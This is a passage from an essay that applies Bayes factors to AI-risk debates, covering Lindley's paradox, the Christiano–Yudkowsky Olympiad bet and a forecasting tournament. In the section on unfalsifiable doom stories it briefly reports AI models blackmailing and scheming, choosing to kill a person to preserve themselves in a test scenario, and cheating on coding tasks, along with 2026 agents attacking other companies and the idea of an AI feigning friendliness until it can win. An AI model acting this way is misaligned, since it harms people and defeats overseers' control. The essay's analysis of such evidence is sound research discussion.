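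Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about the probability of extinction, but a Bayes factor for a capability release doesn't use that probability. It uses the probability of a result, such as a benchmark score, under each of two views. They accept forecasts of such results, which occur often enough to test a forecaster's skill. The weights are harder to test than these forecasts, but they have consequences that can be checked, since someone who gives fast progress a weight of 70% will make poor forecasts for years if progress is slow.

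Converting the Bayes factor into an estimate of the risk again requires unreliable numbers, namely the prior odds between the worldviews and the probability of catastrophe under each. Releases are a poor test of both. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction mostly reflect people's priors, because there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind. This fits well with Bayes factors close to 1.

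The objection also applies to the low-risk side. A reader's comment under the essay asks whether uncertainty also weakens the essay's own confident claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter reasonably adds that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

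Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about false precision applies to the Bayes factor. If someone told a minister that a release favoured the high-risk view by a factor of 1.56, the second decimal place would suggest a measurement, when the inputs were judgements. It would be more honest to say "probably between 1 and 2.6".

### Changing the weights after a release

When the weights are uncertain, people may also be tempted to adjust them after seeing the result. Suppose that after a result far above the trend, someone with the low-risk view says that their weights had always been 40% on fast progress, 15% on slow progress and the rest on steady progress. The low-risk view's marginal likelihood rises from 0.094 to 0.147, and the Bayes factor falls from 1.56 to 1. If they then say that all the weight had been on fast progress, the marginal likelihood becomes 0.30 and the release favours the low-risk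 view by a factor of 2. After a disappointing release, the same person could say that all the weight had been on slow progress, so no release could count against the view.

This mistake is easy to make in good faith, because weights are supposed to change after a release. In the low-risk view, the weight of fast progress should rise from 20% to 64%, and the new weight is right for predicting the next release but wrong for judging the one that has just happened. With the updated weights, the low-risk view would seem to have given the result a probability of 20.8%. If the high-risk view still used its original 14.7%, the Bayes factor would be 0.71, which favours the low-risk view even though it had predicted the result less well. This calculation would use the same result twice, first to update the low-risk view's weights and then to test that view.

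New sub-hypotheses create the same temptation. After the release, someone might suggest that AI was having a short burst of progress before a plateau, which would have made the result 90% probable. They can add this hypothesis, but its weight should be what they would have given it before the release, and it has to come out of the remainder. Even a weight of 2% would add 1.8 percentage points to the low-risk view's 9.4% probability for the result. Judging afterwards whether 2% would have seemed reasonable is very hard, and the same hypothesis may belong in the high-risk view too.

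This problem doesn't affect the likelihoods of simple hypotheses. Zhang notes that when comparing two particular values, it doesn't matter whether someone chose them before or after seeing the data. For example, the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 80% of the time gives ten heads the same probability whenever someone thinks of it. Timing matters for a composite hypothesis because anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the data can put all the weight on the part that fits best.

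A dated forecast prevents this. Before the release, people with each view publish a probability for every outcome. The Bayes factor between two views is then the ratio of the probabilities they published for the outcome that occurred. If people also publish their weights, the views can be updated correctly for later releases. They may still revise their weights, as long as the new ones apply only to releases after the revision.

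The forecast also has to define the outcomes precisely, or people can reinterpret the outcomes instead of the weights. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy.

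A dated forecast commits only the person who made it. Suppose one member of the low-risk camp had given a result far above the trend a 5% probability and another had given it 20%. The high-risk view gives it 14.7%. After such a result, the low-risk camp would naturally quote the 20% forecast, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.74 for the high-risk view over the low-risk view. Its opponents would quote the 5% forecast, which gives 2.9. If the camp had agreed beforehand to use the average of its members' forecasts, its probability would be 12.5% and the Bayes factor about 1.2.

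## Lindley's paradox and the cost of spreading predictions

A camp can protect itself from an embarrassing release by spreading its forecast over many outcomes. But the probabilities in a forecast add up to 1, so any probability given to outcomes that don't happen is unavailable for the one that does. Statisticians know this tradeoff best from Lindley's paradox, in which the same data seem both to refute a precise hypothesis and to support it strongly. People who accuse each other of vagueness about AI risk often rely on the same idea, although the paradox only partly resembles a comparison between two broad worldviews.

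### A precise hypothesis against a diffuse one

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI tool changes how long programmers take to do a standard task. They already know the average time without the tool, and times vary between programmers with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. One hypothesis is that the tool makes no difference. This is a point hypothesis, because it allows only one value for the effect, zero. The alternative hypothesis is that the tool saves or adds time, with probability spread over the possible effects in a bell curve centred on zero, also with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

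A standard significance test uses only the point hypothesis. The researchers calculate the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero as the one they observed. By convention, they reject the point hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%. A result is just significant when the average lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is 10 minutes divided by the square root of the number of people. That threshold is about two minutes with 100 people and little more than a second with a million.

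A Bayesian would compare the two hypotheses instead. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys–Lindley’s paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the point hypothesis when the two standard deviations are equal, as they are here:

Bayes factor = √(1 + n) × exp(−n z² / (2(1 + n)))

In this formula, n is the number of people and z is how many standard errors the average is from zero. In every row of the table z is 1.96, so each result is barely significant at the 5% level. The last column applies to someone who gave each hypothesis a probability of 50% beforehand.

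| People tested | Observed difference (minutes) | Bayes factor for "no effect" | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.196 | 14.7 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0196 | 146 | 99.3% |

Someone using the significance test would reject "no effect" in all four experiments. The Bayesian would agree only about the smallest, and only weakly, and after the largest would be almost certain that the tool does nothing. Robert notes that 16,818 observations are enough to raise a person's confidence in the rejected hypothesis from 50% to 95%, and that 164 are enough to reach 95% if the person started out thinking it ten times as likely as the alternative. He also mentions a test for extrasensory powers where the p-value was 0.003 but the Bayes factor favoured "no such powers" by a factor of 12.

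### The Ockham penalty

The diffuse hypothesis does worse because most of the effects it allows are much too large. The effect that fits best is the one the researchers observed, and for any result 1.96 standard errors from zero, its likelihood is exp(1.96²/2), or about 6.8, times that of "no effect". The diffuse hypothesis includes this effect, but it also gives probability to savings and delays of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, which an experiment with 10,000 people rules out. This makes its likelihood about 100 times lower than that of the best-fitting effect. It therefore has 6.8/100 of the point hypothesis's likelihood, which is the reciprocal of the 14.7 in the table.

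Statisticians call this loss the Ockham penalty. A Bayes factor includes it automatically, because it averages the likelihood over everything a hypothesis allows. In this example, the diffuse hypothesis gains 2.8 bits by including an effect that fits and loses 6.6 bits by including the others. Larger experiments increase the penalty because they rule out more of the effects.

In the table, the observed difference shrinks exactly as fast as the standard error, which Robert points out would not normally happen. If the tool saved two minutes, the average from 10,000 people would lie about 20 standard errors from zero, and both methods would strongly reject "no effect". If the tool did nothing, a significant result would still occur by chance one time in twenty, however many people took part. With enough data, the Bayes factor therefore nearly always favors the true hypothesis. The paradox shows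 that a p-value of 5% means something different in a large experiment than in a small one.

### More data or a wider spread

Dennis Lindley published the paradox in 1957, and M. S. Bartlett corrected a slip in it the same year. According to Lovric's *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (2025), Lindley had spread the alternative's probability evenly over an interval but left the interval's width out of his formula. Bartlett restored the width and noticed that it greatly affects the result. If the interval is infinitely wide, the formula favors the point hypothesis whatever the data are, which Bartlett called a "silly answer".

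The effect appears well before the width is infinite. Suppose 100 people take part and the average differs from zero by 2.5 minutes, which is 2.5 standard errors and gives a p-value of about 1.2%. If the alternative spreads its probability with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the Bayes factor favours a real effect by a factor of 2.2. With a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the same data favour "no effect" by a factor of 4.4, and with 1,000 minutes, by a factor of 44. Lovric warns that an analyst could "prove" any point hypothesis by making the alternative vague enough.

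Lovric argues for separating Lindley's effect, which comes from a growing sample, from Bartlett's, which comes from a widening prior, and criticises Robert for describing Bartlett's effect under Lindley's name in a 1993 paper. Robert's later paper treats them as two readings of one formula, in which n can stand for either the sample size or the width of the prior. Robert is right mathematically, because only the width of the prior relative to the standard error matters. At a fixed z, making the prior ten times wider therefore has practically the same effect as testing a hundred times as many people. But Lovric's distinction is useful in practice, because a prior of 1,000 minutes is a bad choice that an analyst can correct, while a large sample is not a mistake.

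Bartlett's effect matters more for AI risk, where major releases are few and people can choose how widely to spread their forecasts. Robert does not consider the effect paradoxical, because someone who has no idea what the alternative predicts has no grounds for preferring it to a hypothesis that makes a definite prediction. He concludes that a Bayes factor requires a realistic model of the alternative. Claims like "AI will go wrong somehow" and "we will manage somehow" are too vague to serve as such models.

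### Jeffreys, and hypotheses that are not quite points

Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace the paradox to Harold Jeffreys, who found it before Lindley and discussed it in 16 articles and two books between 1935 and 1957. The problem also appears in a letter he wrote to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1934. Jeffreys was fitting curves to the travel times of earthquake waves and wanted to know when to keep the last term of the curve. The usual rule was to keep it if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, but Jeffreys wanted a rule he could justify. He concluded that no fixed multiple works, because the evidence for a point hypothesis grows with the square root of the sample size.

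Lindley credited Jeffreys, but thought Jeffreys had emphasised how similar his tests were to Fisher's. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys repeatedly stressed the difference, though he often played down its importance for samples of moderate size. Lovric quotes Jeffreys as saying that the two kinds of test would give opposite answers only very rarely. That may have been true in his day, but geneticists now routinely work with millions of observations.

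Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox can arise without a point hypothesis, as long as the sceptic expects effects closer to zero than the believer does. Many people blame the point hypothesis, because it can seem strange to give exactly zero a probability of 50% when almost any real tool has some effect, if only of a fraction of a second. Suppose the sceptic in the example instead allows for tiny effects, with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes, while the believer keeps the standard deviation of 10 minutes. A just-significant result then favours the sceptic by a factor of 27 with 10,000 people and 98 with a million.

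However, the factor can no longer exceed 100, the ratio of the two widths. With a point hypothesis, it has no upper limit. This difference matters for worldviews because none of them predicts an exact value for anything.

Lovric recommends replacing the point null hypothesis with an interval of effects too small to matter in practice. With enough data, a just-significant difference falls well inside this interval, and a significance test designed for intervals also finds the effect negligible. The two methods then agree, but the Bayes factor still favours the narrower hypothesis.

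### How much of this carries over to worldviews

The Ockham penalty applies to any hypothesis that spreads its predictions, including a worldview about AI risk. The amount of spread still matters as evidence accumulates. In the programming example, doubling the alternative's width roughly doubles the Bayes factor for "no effect", whether ten thousand people take part or a million. Similarly, the weights in a worldview still matter however many releases there are.

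Lindley's paradox involves large Bayes factors because one hypothesis makes a sharp prediction and the other a diffuse one. Rival AI risk worldviews both make diffuse predictions that overlap heavily, so the Bayes factors between them are small. The paradox therefore doesn't explain why releases are weak evidence. If one camp made sharp predictions, releases would be much stronger evidence, and could easily count against that camp.

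Suppose two forecasters predict a benchmark score using bell curves with the same centre. The confident forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cautious forecaster's has a standard deviation of 2.

| Distance of the score from the centre | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 for the confident forecaster |
| 0.5 | 2.5 for the confident forecaster |
| 1 | 1.6 for the cautious forecaster |
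| 1.5 | 17 for the cautious forecaster |
| 2 | about 450 for the cautious forecaster |

One score can favor the confident forecaster by at most a factor of 4, again the ratio of the widths, but there is no limit to how strongly it can count against them. The expected evidence for the confident forecaster's curve is about 1.3 bits if that curve is right, compared with about 8.8 bits for the cautious forecaster's curve if that one is right. A narrow forecast therefore gains modestly when it is right and loses heavily when it is wrong.

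The running example shows how small the penalty for a worldview can be. Suppose another forecaster is certain that progress is steady, and is right. The low-risk view gives steady progress a weight of 50%, so its marginal likelihood is always at least half of this forecaster's, a gap of at most one bit however many releases there are. The high-risk view gives steady progress 45%, so its gap is at most about 1.15 bits. The penalty for also giving weight to slow and fast progress is nearly the same for both worldviews, so in the end they are only about 0.15 bits apart.

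Lindley's paradox has no such limit because the diffuse alternative gives no weight to an effect of exactly zero, even though more data can concentrate its weight ever closer to that point.

A forecaster who never learns from earlier releases has no such protection either. Suppose they give each of the four outcomes in the running example a probability of 25% before every release. If progress is steady, they lose an average of 0.32 bits per release to the forecaster who expects steady progress. After ten releases they are about 3.2 bits behind, a factor of roughly 9, and the gap keeps growing. A forecaster who spreads belief over several hypotheses and then learns which is right loses little, and much less in the long run than one who always treats the four outcomes as equally likely.

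### The dispute over vague risk views

People who argue about AI risk have used the Ockham penalty against each other. One such argument, in a late 2023 feedback thread on the forum LessWrong called *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, was apparently between the alignment researcher Alex Turner and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site.

Habryka had written that he expected AI to look pretty great "until it explodes". Turner objected that if one hypothesis "smears probability over a wider range of outcomes" while his own theory of alignment predicts events more sharply, the evidence should favour his. He thought a theory was weaker if it allowed anything to happen before the explosion, and that it should give way to one that concentrates its probability better and makes predictions about both present and future AI.

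Habryka answered that the two models would probably make the same short-term predictions and so would get equal credit. The evidence that distinguishes them will come later, when there is a decent chance that everyone will be dead. He agreed that this is unfortunate but saw no conflict with Bayes' rule. He said that if people are still alive in 20 or 30 years, that will count against his view, and he will be happy to take it into account.

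Turner did not accept that the predictions were the same. He said that his views on AI risk grew out of the model he uses for ordinary AI research, which makes so many detailed predictions that his opinion of how hard alignment is changes from week to week. He gave several examples of ideas behind the pessimistic view that, in his opinion, had predicted badly:

- If it is laborious and fragile to specify complex human goals, it should have been very hard to get GPT-4 to help people in the way they intended.
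- If it is hard for an AI to reason about its own future behaviour, constitutional AI should have worked poorly. In this method, a model judges possible training data against written principles such as "be nice".
- If intelligence is a package deal, in which the useful abilities can't be separated from the pursuit of goals, it should be hard to change one tendency of a model alone. Researchers have done this with steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Turner said that he had predicted these results in conversation and that his opponent had expected the opposite.

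Turner is right about the arithmetic, but the size of the Bayes factor depends on what the pessimists would have predicted in advance. Suppose a helpful GPT-4 had a probability of 90% under Turner's theory. If its probability was 20% under the pessimistic theory, the Bayes factor is 4.5 in Turner's favour, but if it was 75%, the factor is only 1.2. The thread contains support for both figures. One participant recalled that in 2019 he thought it plausible that such good behaviour would take much more research, and he was surprised that simple training on human feedback was enough. Another said he would have predicted GPT-4's behaviour correctly in 2019 if someone had described its training to him. He expected the method to fail later, in systems that understand their own situation well and pursue goals in ways people can't inspect.

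Both are recollections, and people tend to remember having expected what happened. The conversation about steering vectors is better evidence because the two sides disagreed before they knew the result. But it concerns a single result, which bears on only one of several arguments for pessimism.

Habryka's position was also less vague than Turner suggested. "AI will look great until it explodes" is a definite prediction about the period before the explosion, and it would have been wrong if AI had looked useless or obviously hostile from the start. A sharper theory of alignment that also predicts good behaviour from current systems therefore gains little support over Habryka's position when those systems behave well.

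#### Whether the theory covers the present at all

Another commenter in the thread gave a different defence of the pessimists, comparing their theory to a theory of good moves in Go. If someone who holds that theory guesses a chess move badly, that is no evidence against the theory. Classical worries about alignment concern the period after AGI (AI that can do most of what people can), so uninformed claims by their supporters about the period before AGI should hardly count against the worries. The commenter added that a good prediction about current AI shouldn't count in their favour either. On this account, the only way to judge the worries before AGI arrives is to look at the arguments for them.

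This position is consistent, and it is fair because its holders give up credit as well as blame. It means the Bayes factor from current systems is exactly 1. But it only works if current and future AI are as different as chess and Go, and Turner saw no reason to believe this. He thought there was at least a 50% chance that future systems would be a natural outgrowth of today's language models, with some additional software around them. If he is right, a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should apply to both.

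Someone who defends the theory by saying that good behaviour is outside its scope can't also treat a model's blackmail attempt as confirmation.

### The charge that a theory of doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a later version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. In their summary of the book, powerful AIs kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing preferences very different from human ones.

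Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with some support from existing systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They consider a theory about deep learning, the method behind current AI, "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but no testable ones about earlier systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theory was always compatible with the new evidence.

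Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer of sorts in the material that accompanies their book, which Barnett and colleagues quote at length. They list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, regular cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. They say these cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and contrast sharply with the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice.

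Pessimists consider friendly behaviour much weaker evidence than optimists do. Developers trained the models until they said friendly things, so a model's assurance that it is friendly reveals little about what is going on inside it. Pessimists also expect a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it on the first try. On this view, AI will become more obedient as developers practise on weak systems, which optimists also predict.

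#### What the behaviour of current models can show

Misbehaviour can legitimately count as stronger evidence than friendliness. Suppose that one conversation in 100 would contain serious misbehaviour if AIs have alien drives, and one in 1,000 if it is easy to make them nice. A case of misbehaviour then favours alien drives by a factor of 10, while a friendly conversation favours niceness by a factor of only 1.009.

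But small factors compound, and a hundred friendly conversations would together favour niceness by a factor of about 2.5. Barnett and colleagues stress that millions of people talk to AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. With these numbers, the evidence would favour niceness overall if fewer than about one conversation in 250 contained serious misbehaviour. A list of bad cases therefore isn't enough without the number of good ones. The calculation assumes that each conversation is independent evidence, which is doubtful because millions of them involve the same few models, and so provide less evidence about AIs in general than conversations with many different models would.

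Friendly conversations can't test the idea that an AI is only pretending to be nice until it can win. A perfect pretender would behave exactly like a friendly AI, so the Bayes factor would be 1 after any number of conversations. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

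They are right about the coworker, but mainly because of the prior odds. The cookies are weak evidence, since a generous coworker and a patient poisoner would both bring them. People dismiss the poisoner because long experience has shown that poisoners are extremely rare among coworkers. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AIs, so the example mostly shows that the two sides start from different priors.

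Barnett and colleagues have a better objection to the list of misbehaviour. They say everything on it is distinctly human. Hitler was a person, for example, so an AI that praises him is hardly showing alien motives. They think a theory of "human drives" fits the list better. In terms of Bayes factors, Yudkowsky and Soares compared their theory with only one rival, the claim that it's easy to make AIs nice. The same cases can be strong evidence against that rival without favouring alien drives over human ones.

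An AI with human drives isn't necessarily safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans, and that the worst behaviour is as rare among chatbots as among people. This rarity is only partly reassuring, because a few people with great power have done enormous harm.

#### Whether the charge holds

Barnett and colleagues make two accusations that don't fit together very well. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say it would "most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting, which rarely happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it; if not, the rarity of such cases is no evidence against it. Their more careful complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares adjust the theory after each result. That would be the same mistake as changing the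 weights in a worldview after a release, and comparing what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote beforehand with what happened would settle whether they made it.

A Bayesian would also ask which rival the theory is unfalsifiable against. If two views make the same predictions for the next five years, "unfalsifiable" applies equally to both. Suppose one forecaster expects extremely capable AI and a good outcome, and another expects extremely capable AI and extinction. If progress stalled, both would be proved wrong, but for some time no observation could prove only one of them wrong.

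Falsifiability in the ordinary sense is less symmetrical. No unsuccessful search refutes "there is an undiscovered cave on this island", but a single discovery refutes "there is no undiscovered cave". Similarly, no safe year refutes the claim that superintelligent AI would eventually kill everyone. Safe years with weak AI are little evidence against that claim, just as searching the beach provides little evidence against a supposed cave in the mountains.

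Defenders of the pessimistic view often say that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, and this is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but if its half-life is one minute, it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. Physicists are confident about the hour because the same theory makes precise predictions for shorter periods, and these have been confirmed. For example, half of the atoms in a large sample decay in the first minute. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable record of intermediate predictions, so their confidence has to come almost entirely from their arguments. Those arguments may be good, but an impressive release is only weak evidence for them.

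The incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, partly test the charge. They are evidence against the view that AIs trained by current methods would hardly ever act against their developers' wishes on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who had named reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) among the most plausible future risks. They don't show that the agents had alien goals, since people also cheat and steal to reach their goals.

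### Near-term success and the prediction of catastrophe

Turner and the pessimists both hope that correct near-term predictions will support their claims about catastrophe. Whether they will depends on how the predictions are connected to those claims. Suppose an astronomer predicts eclipses perfectly and also believes that the next one will bring a plague. Each correct prediction supports the astronomer's whole theory over that of someone who predicts eclipses badly, but not over that of a colleague who uses the same astronomy and doesn't believe in the plague.

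The same is often true of capability forecasts, as the two endings of *AI 2027* illustrate. An accurate forecaster may deserve more trust in general, but skill at extrapolating benchmark scores is only weak evidence of skill at judging what a superintelligence would want.

Near-term results can be evidence about catastrophic risk when both depend on the same mechanism. Turner's theory is that an AI gets most of its values from its training data. Suppose someone gives this theory a probability of 50% and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is true and 40% if it is false. Their overall estimate of the risk is 25%. They then learn of an alignment result that was 90% probable if the theory is true and 30% if it is false. Their probability for the theory rises to 75%, and their estimate of the risk falls to 17.5%.

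This calculation assumes that whatever shapes the values of current models will also shape those of a superintelligence. Suppose the person thinks there is only a 50% chance of this, and that otherwise the risk is 25% whether or not the theory holds for current models. The same result then lowers their estimate only to about 21%. If they are certain the mechanism won't carry over, the estimate stays at 25%, which is what the comparison with Go implies.

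The answer therefore depends mainly on how likely the mechanism studied by both sides in the LessWrong exchange is to persist in much more capable AI. Neither side stated this probability. Someone who puts it near zero can reasonably ignore most news that current models behave well. They must also ignore news that current models behave badly, so they lose most of their chances to find out they are wrong before it matters.

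## What recorded forecasts show

Most of the probabilities in the calculations so far are invented, and real worldviews might overlap much less than the high-risk and low-risk views in the running example. Checking this requires probabilities that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. Such records are scarce, and most compare individuals or professions, not worldviews. A few still come close enough to comparing worldviews to test the claim that capability releases are weak evidence.

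### The Olympiad bet

After their 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to forecast whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% probability to a gold medal in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

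A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 16/8, or one bit, while no gold medal would favour Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that the answer was yes.

The bet produced far more evidence than anyone could have expected beforehand. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected evidence in his favour was

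0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

This is close to the 0.044 bits for a release in the running example. An observer would need nearly 130 independent bets like this one, on average, to move from 10% to 90% confidence in Yudkowsky's view. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for better bets, including an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could also lose badly, but they found no "clean disagreements" that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as developers spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least not until people had already dealt with the risk from misaligned AI. Christiano was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before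 any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano said he didn't think worldviews "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

He also listed deeper disagreements that the Olympiad would barely test, including whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete. Both men thought these mattered more than a mathematics contest, but they couldn't turn any of them into a question they would answer differently. Their failure is fairly strong support for the claim, since both were trying to find such a question.

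However, both men were worried about misaligned AI. The bet compared two high-risk views that differ about how suddenly AI will improve, so it can't show how far apart a high-risk and a low-risk view would be.

#### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would affect his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. To be consistent, he should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7% if no AI won gold.

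These are changes of weight within Christiano's own view. They moved him towards Yudkowsky's opinions about speed, but in 2021 he had said that the danger from misaligned AI hardly depends on the speed of takeoff. He also expected smaller changes if AI won gold in only some of the four years without being able to solve the hardest problems, and it won gold only in the last year.

#### The objection that one bit is too much

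Christiano originally wrote that, after a gold medal, someone who had trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. One commenter called this "far too strong" and proposed a factor of about 1.05, because neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right.

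The disagreement comes from comparing different hypotheses. The factor between the two published forecasts is exactly 2, but the factor between the worldviews depends on how faithfully the forecasts represent them. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the men's numbers reflected their worldviews, and that otherwise the probability of a gold medal was 12% under both worldviews. The marginal likelihoods are then 12.4% and 11.6%, and the factor is 1.07, close to the commenter's figure. If the chance is one in two, the factor is 1.4.

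Yudkowsky's forecast was not especially bold either. Another commenter gave a gold medal a 30% chance, and a third thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. A prediction market on the question stood at 58% until someone bet it down to 40%. The result favours even the 40% price over Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2.5. The third commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet but thought his own reasons were different, so the result also supports at least some people who took that side without sharing Yudkowsky's worldview.

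### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger record fits the claim less well. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were relevant experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

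| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more on every question. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, or six bits of evidence. That would raise a 10% probability for the experts' view to 88%. In the running example, releases can provide at most one bit in total, however many there are.

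#### Why the four ratios don't simply multiply

The results are not independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and a forecaster who had known this in 2022 would have raised all four probabilities together. An invented pair of sub-hypotheses shows how much difference this makes:

| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY | Olympiad gold | Experts' weight | Superforecasters' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
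| Slow progress | 5.3% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 60% | 90% |
| Fast progress | 45.6% | 60.6% | 90.3% | 21.2% | 40% | 10% |

Averaging with these weights reproduces all eight published probabilities. For instance, the experts' probability for the gold medal is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 21.2%, or 8.6%. But the probability of all four results together is about 5.3% under fast progress and practically zero under slow progress. The experts' probability for all four is therefore 2.1% and the superforecasters' is 0.53%, so the Bayes factor is 4 instead of 65. This is the cap on accumulated evidence, which equals the ratio of the two groups' weights for fast progress.

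Other weights fit the published numbers equally well. If the experts gave fast progress 50% and the superforecasters gave it 5%, with suitable likelihoods, the factor would be about 10. Nobody can tell which weights are closer to the truth, because the published figures give a probability for each result separately but no joint probability for all four. But even a factor of 4 is two bits, twice the limit in the running example. So real groups can disagree about the speed of progress by more than the two invented views do, and a few years of releases can then provide noticeable evidence for one group's view over the other's.

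#### Experts and superforecasters are not worldviews

This evidence concerns two groups, specialists and superforecasters, and opinions about catastrophe vary within each. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were on average more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. This difference does not by itself show that the specialists understood AI better or that their worry is more credible.

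The Olympiad question shows why this conclusion is too hasty. Christiano gave the gold medal an 8% chance, nearly the same as the tournament's experts, although he had been worried about misaligned AI for years. Yudkowsky gave it twice that. The terms of the two questions differed slightly, but the forecasts suggest that people who worry about AI can disagree considerably about the next few years. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of 7, and Christiano's over theirs by a factor of only 3.5.

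A better test is to compare individuals' forecasting accuracy with their fear of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the outcomes had strongly favoured a high-risk view over a low-risk one, the more worried participants should have scored better.

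This finding is tentative for two reasons. With at most 169 people, a true correlation of about 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. The accuracy scores also cover all 38 resolved questions, including ones on renewable energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so the other questions could mask good AI forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had nearly identical accuracy.

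The scoring may also have hidden an advantage for people who expected rapid change in AI. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change therefore improved accuracy on most questions but reduced it on the AI questions. A correlation that used only the AI questions would be more informative, but it would be noisy because it would rest on about four related results.

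More forecasts will resolve in 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts, but if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters.

#### Four months without agreement

The tournament also tested whether arguments could bring the two sides together. Participants had incentives to share their best ones over four months, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views.

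Their explanation is less charitable to the participants than weak evidence would be. They think the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people with limited rationality look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

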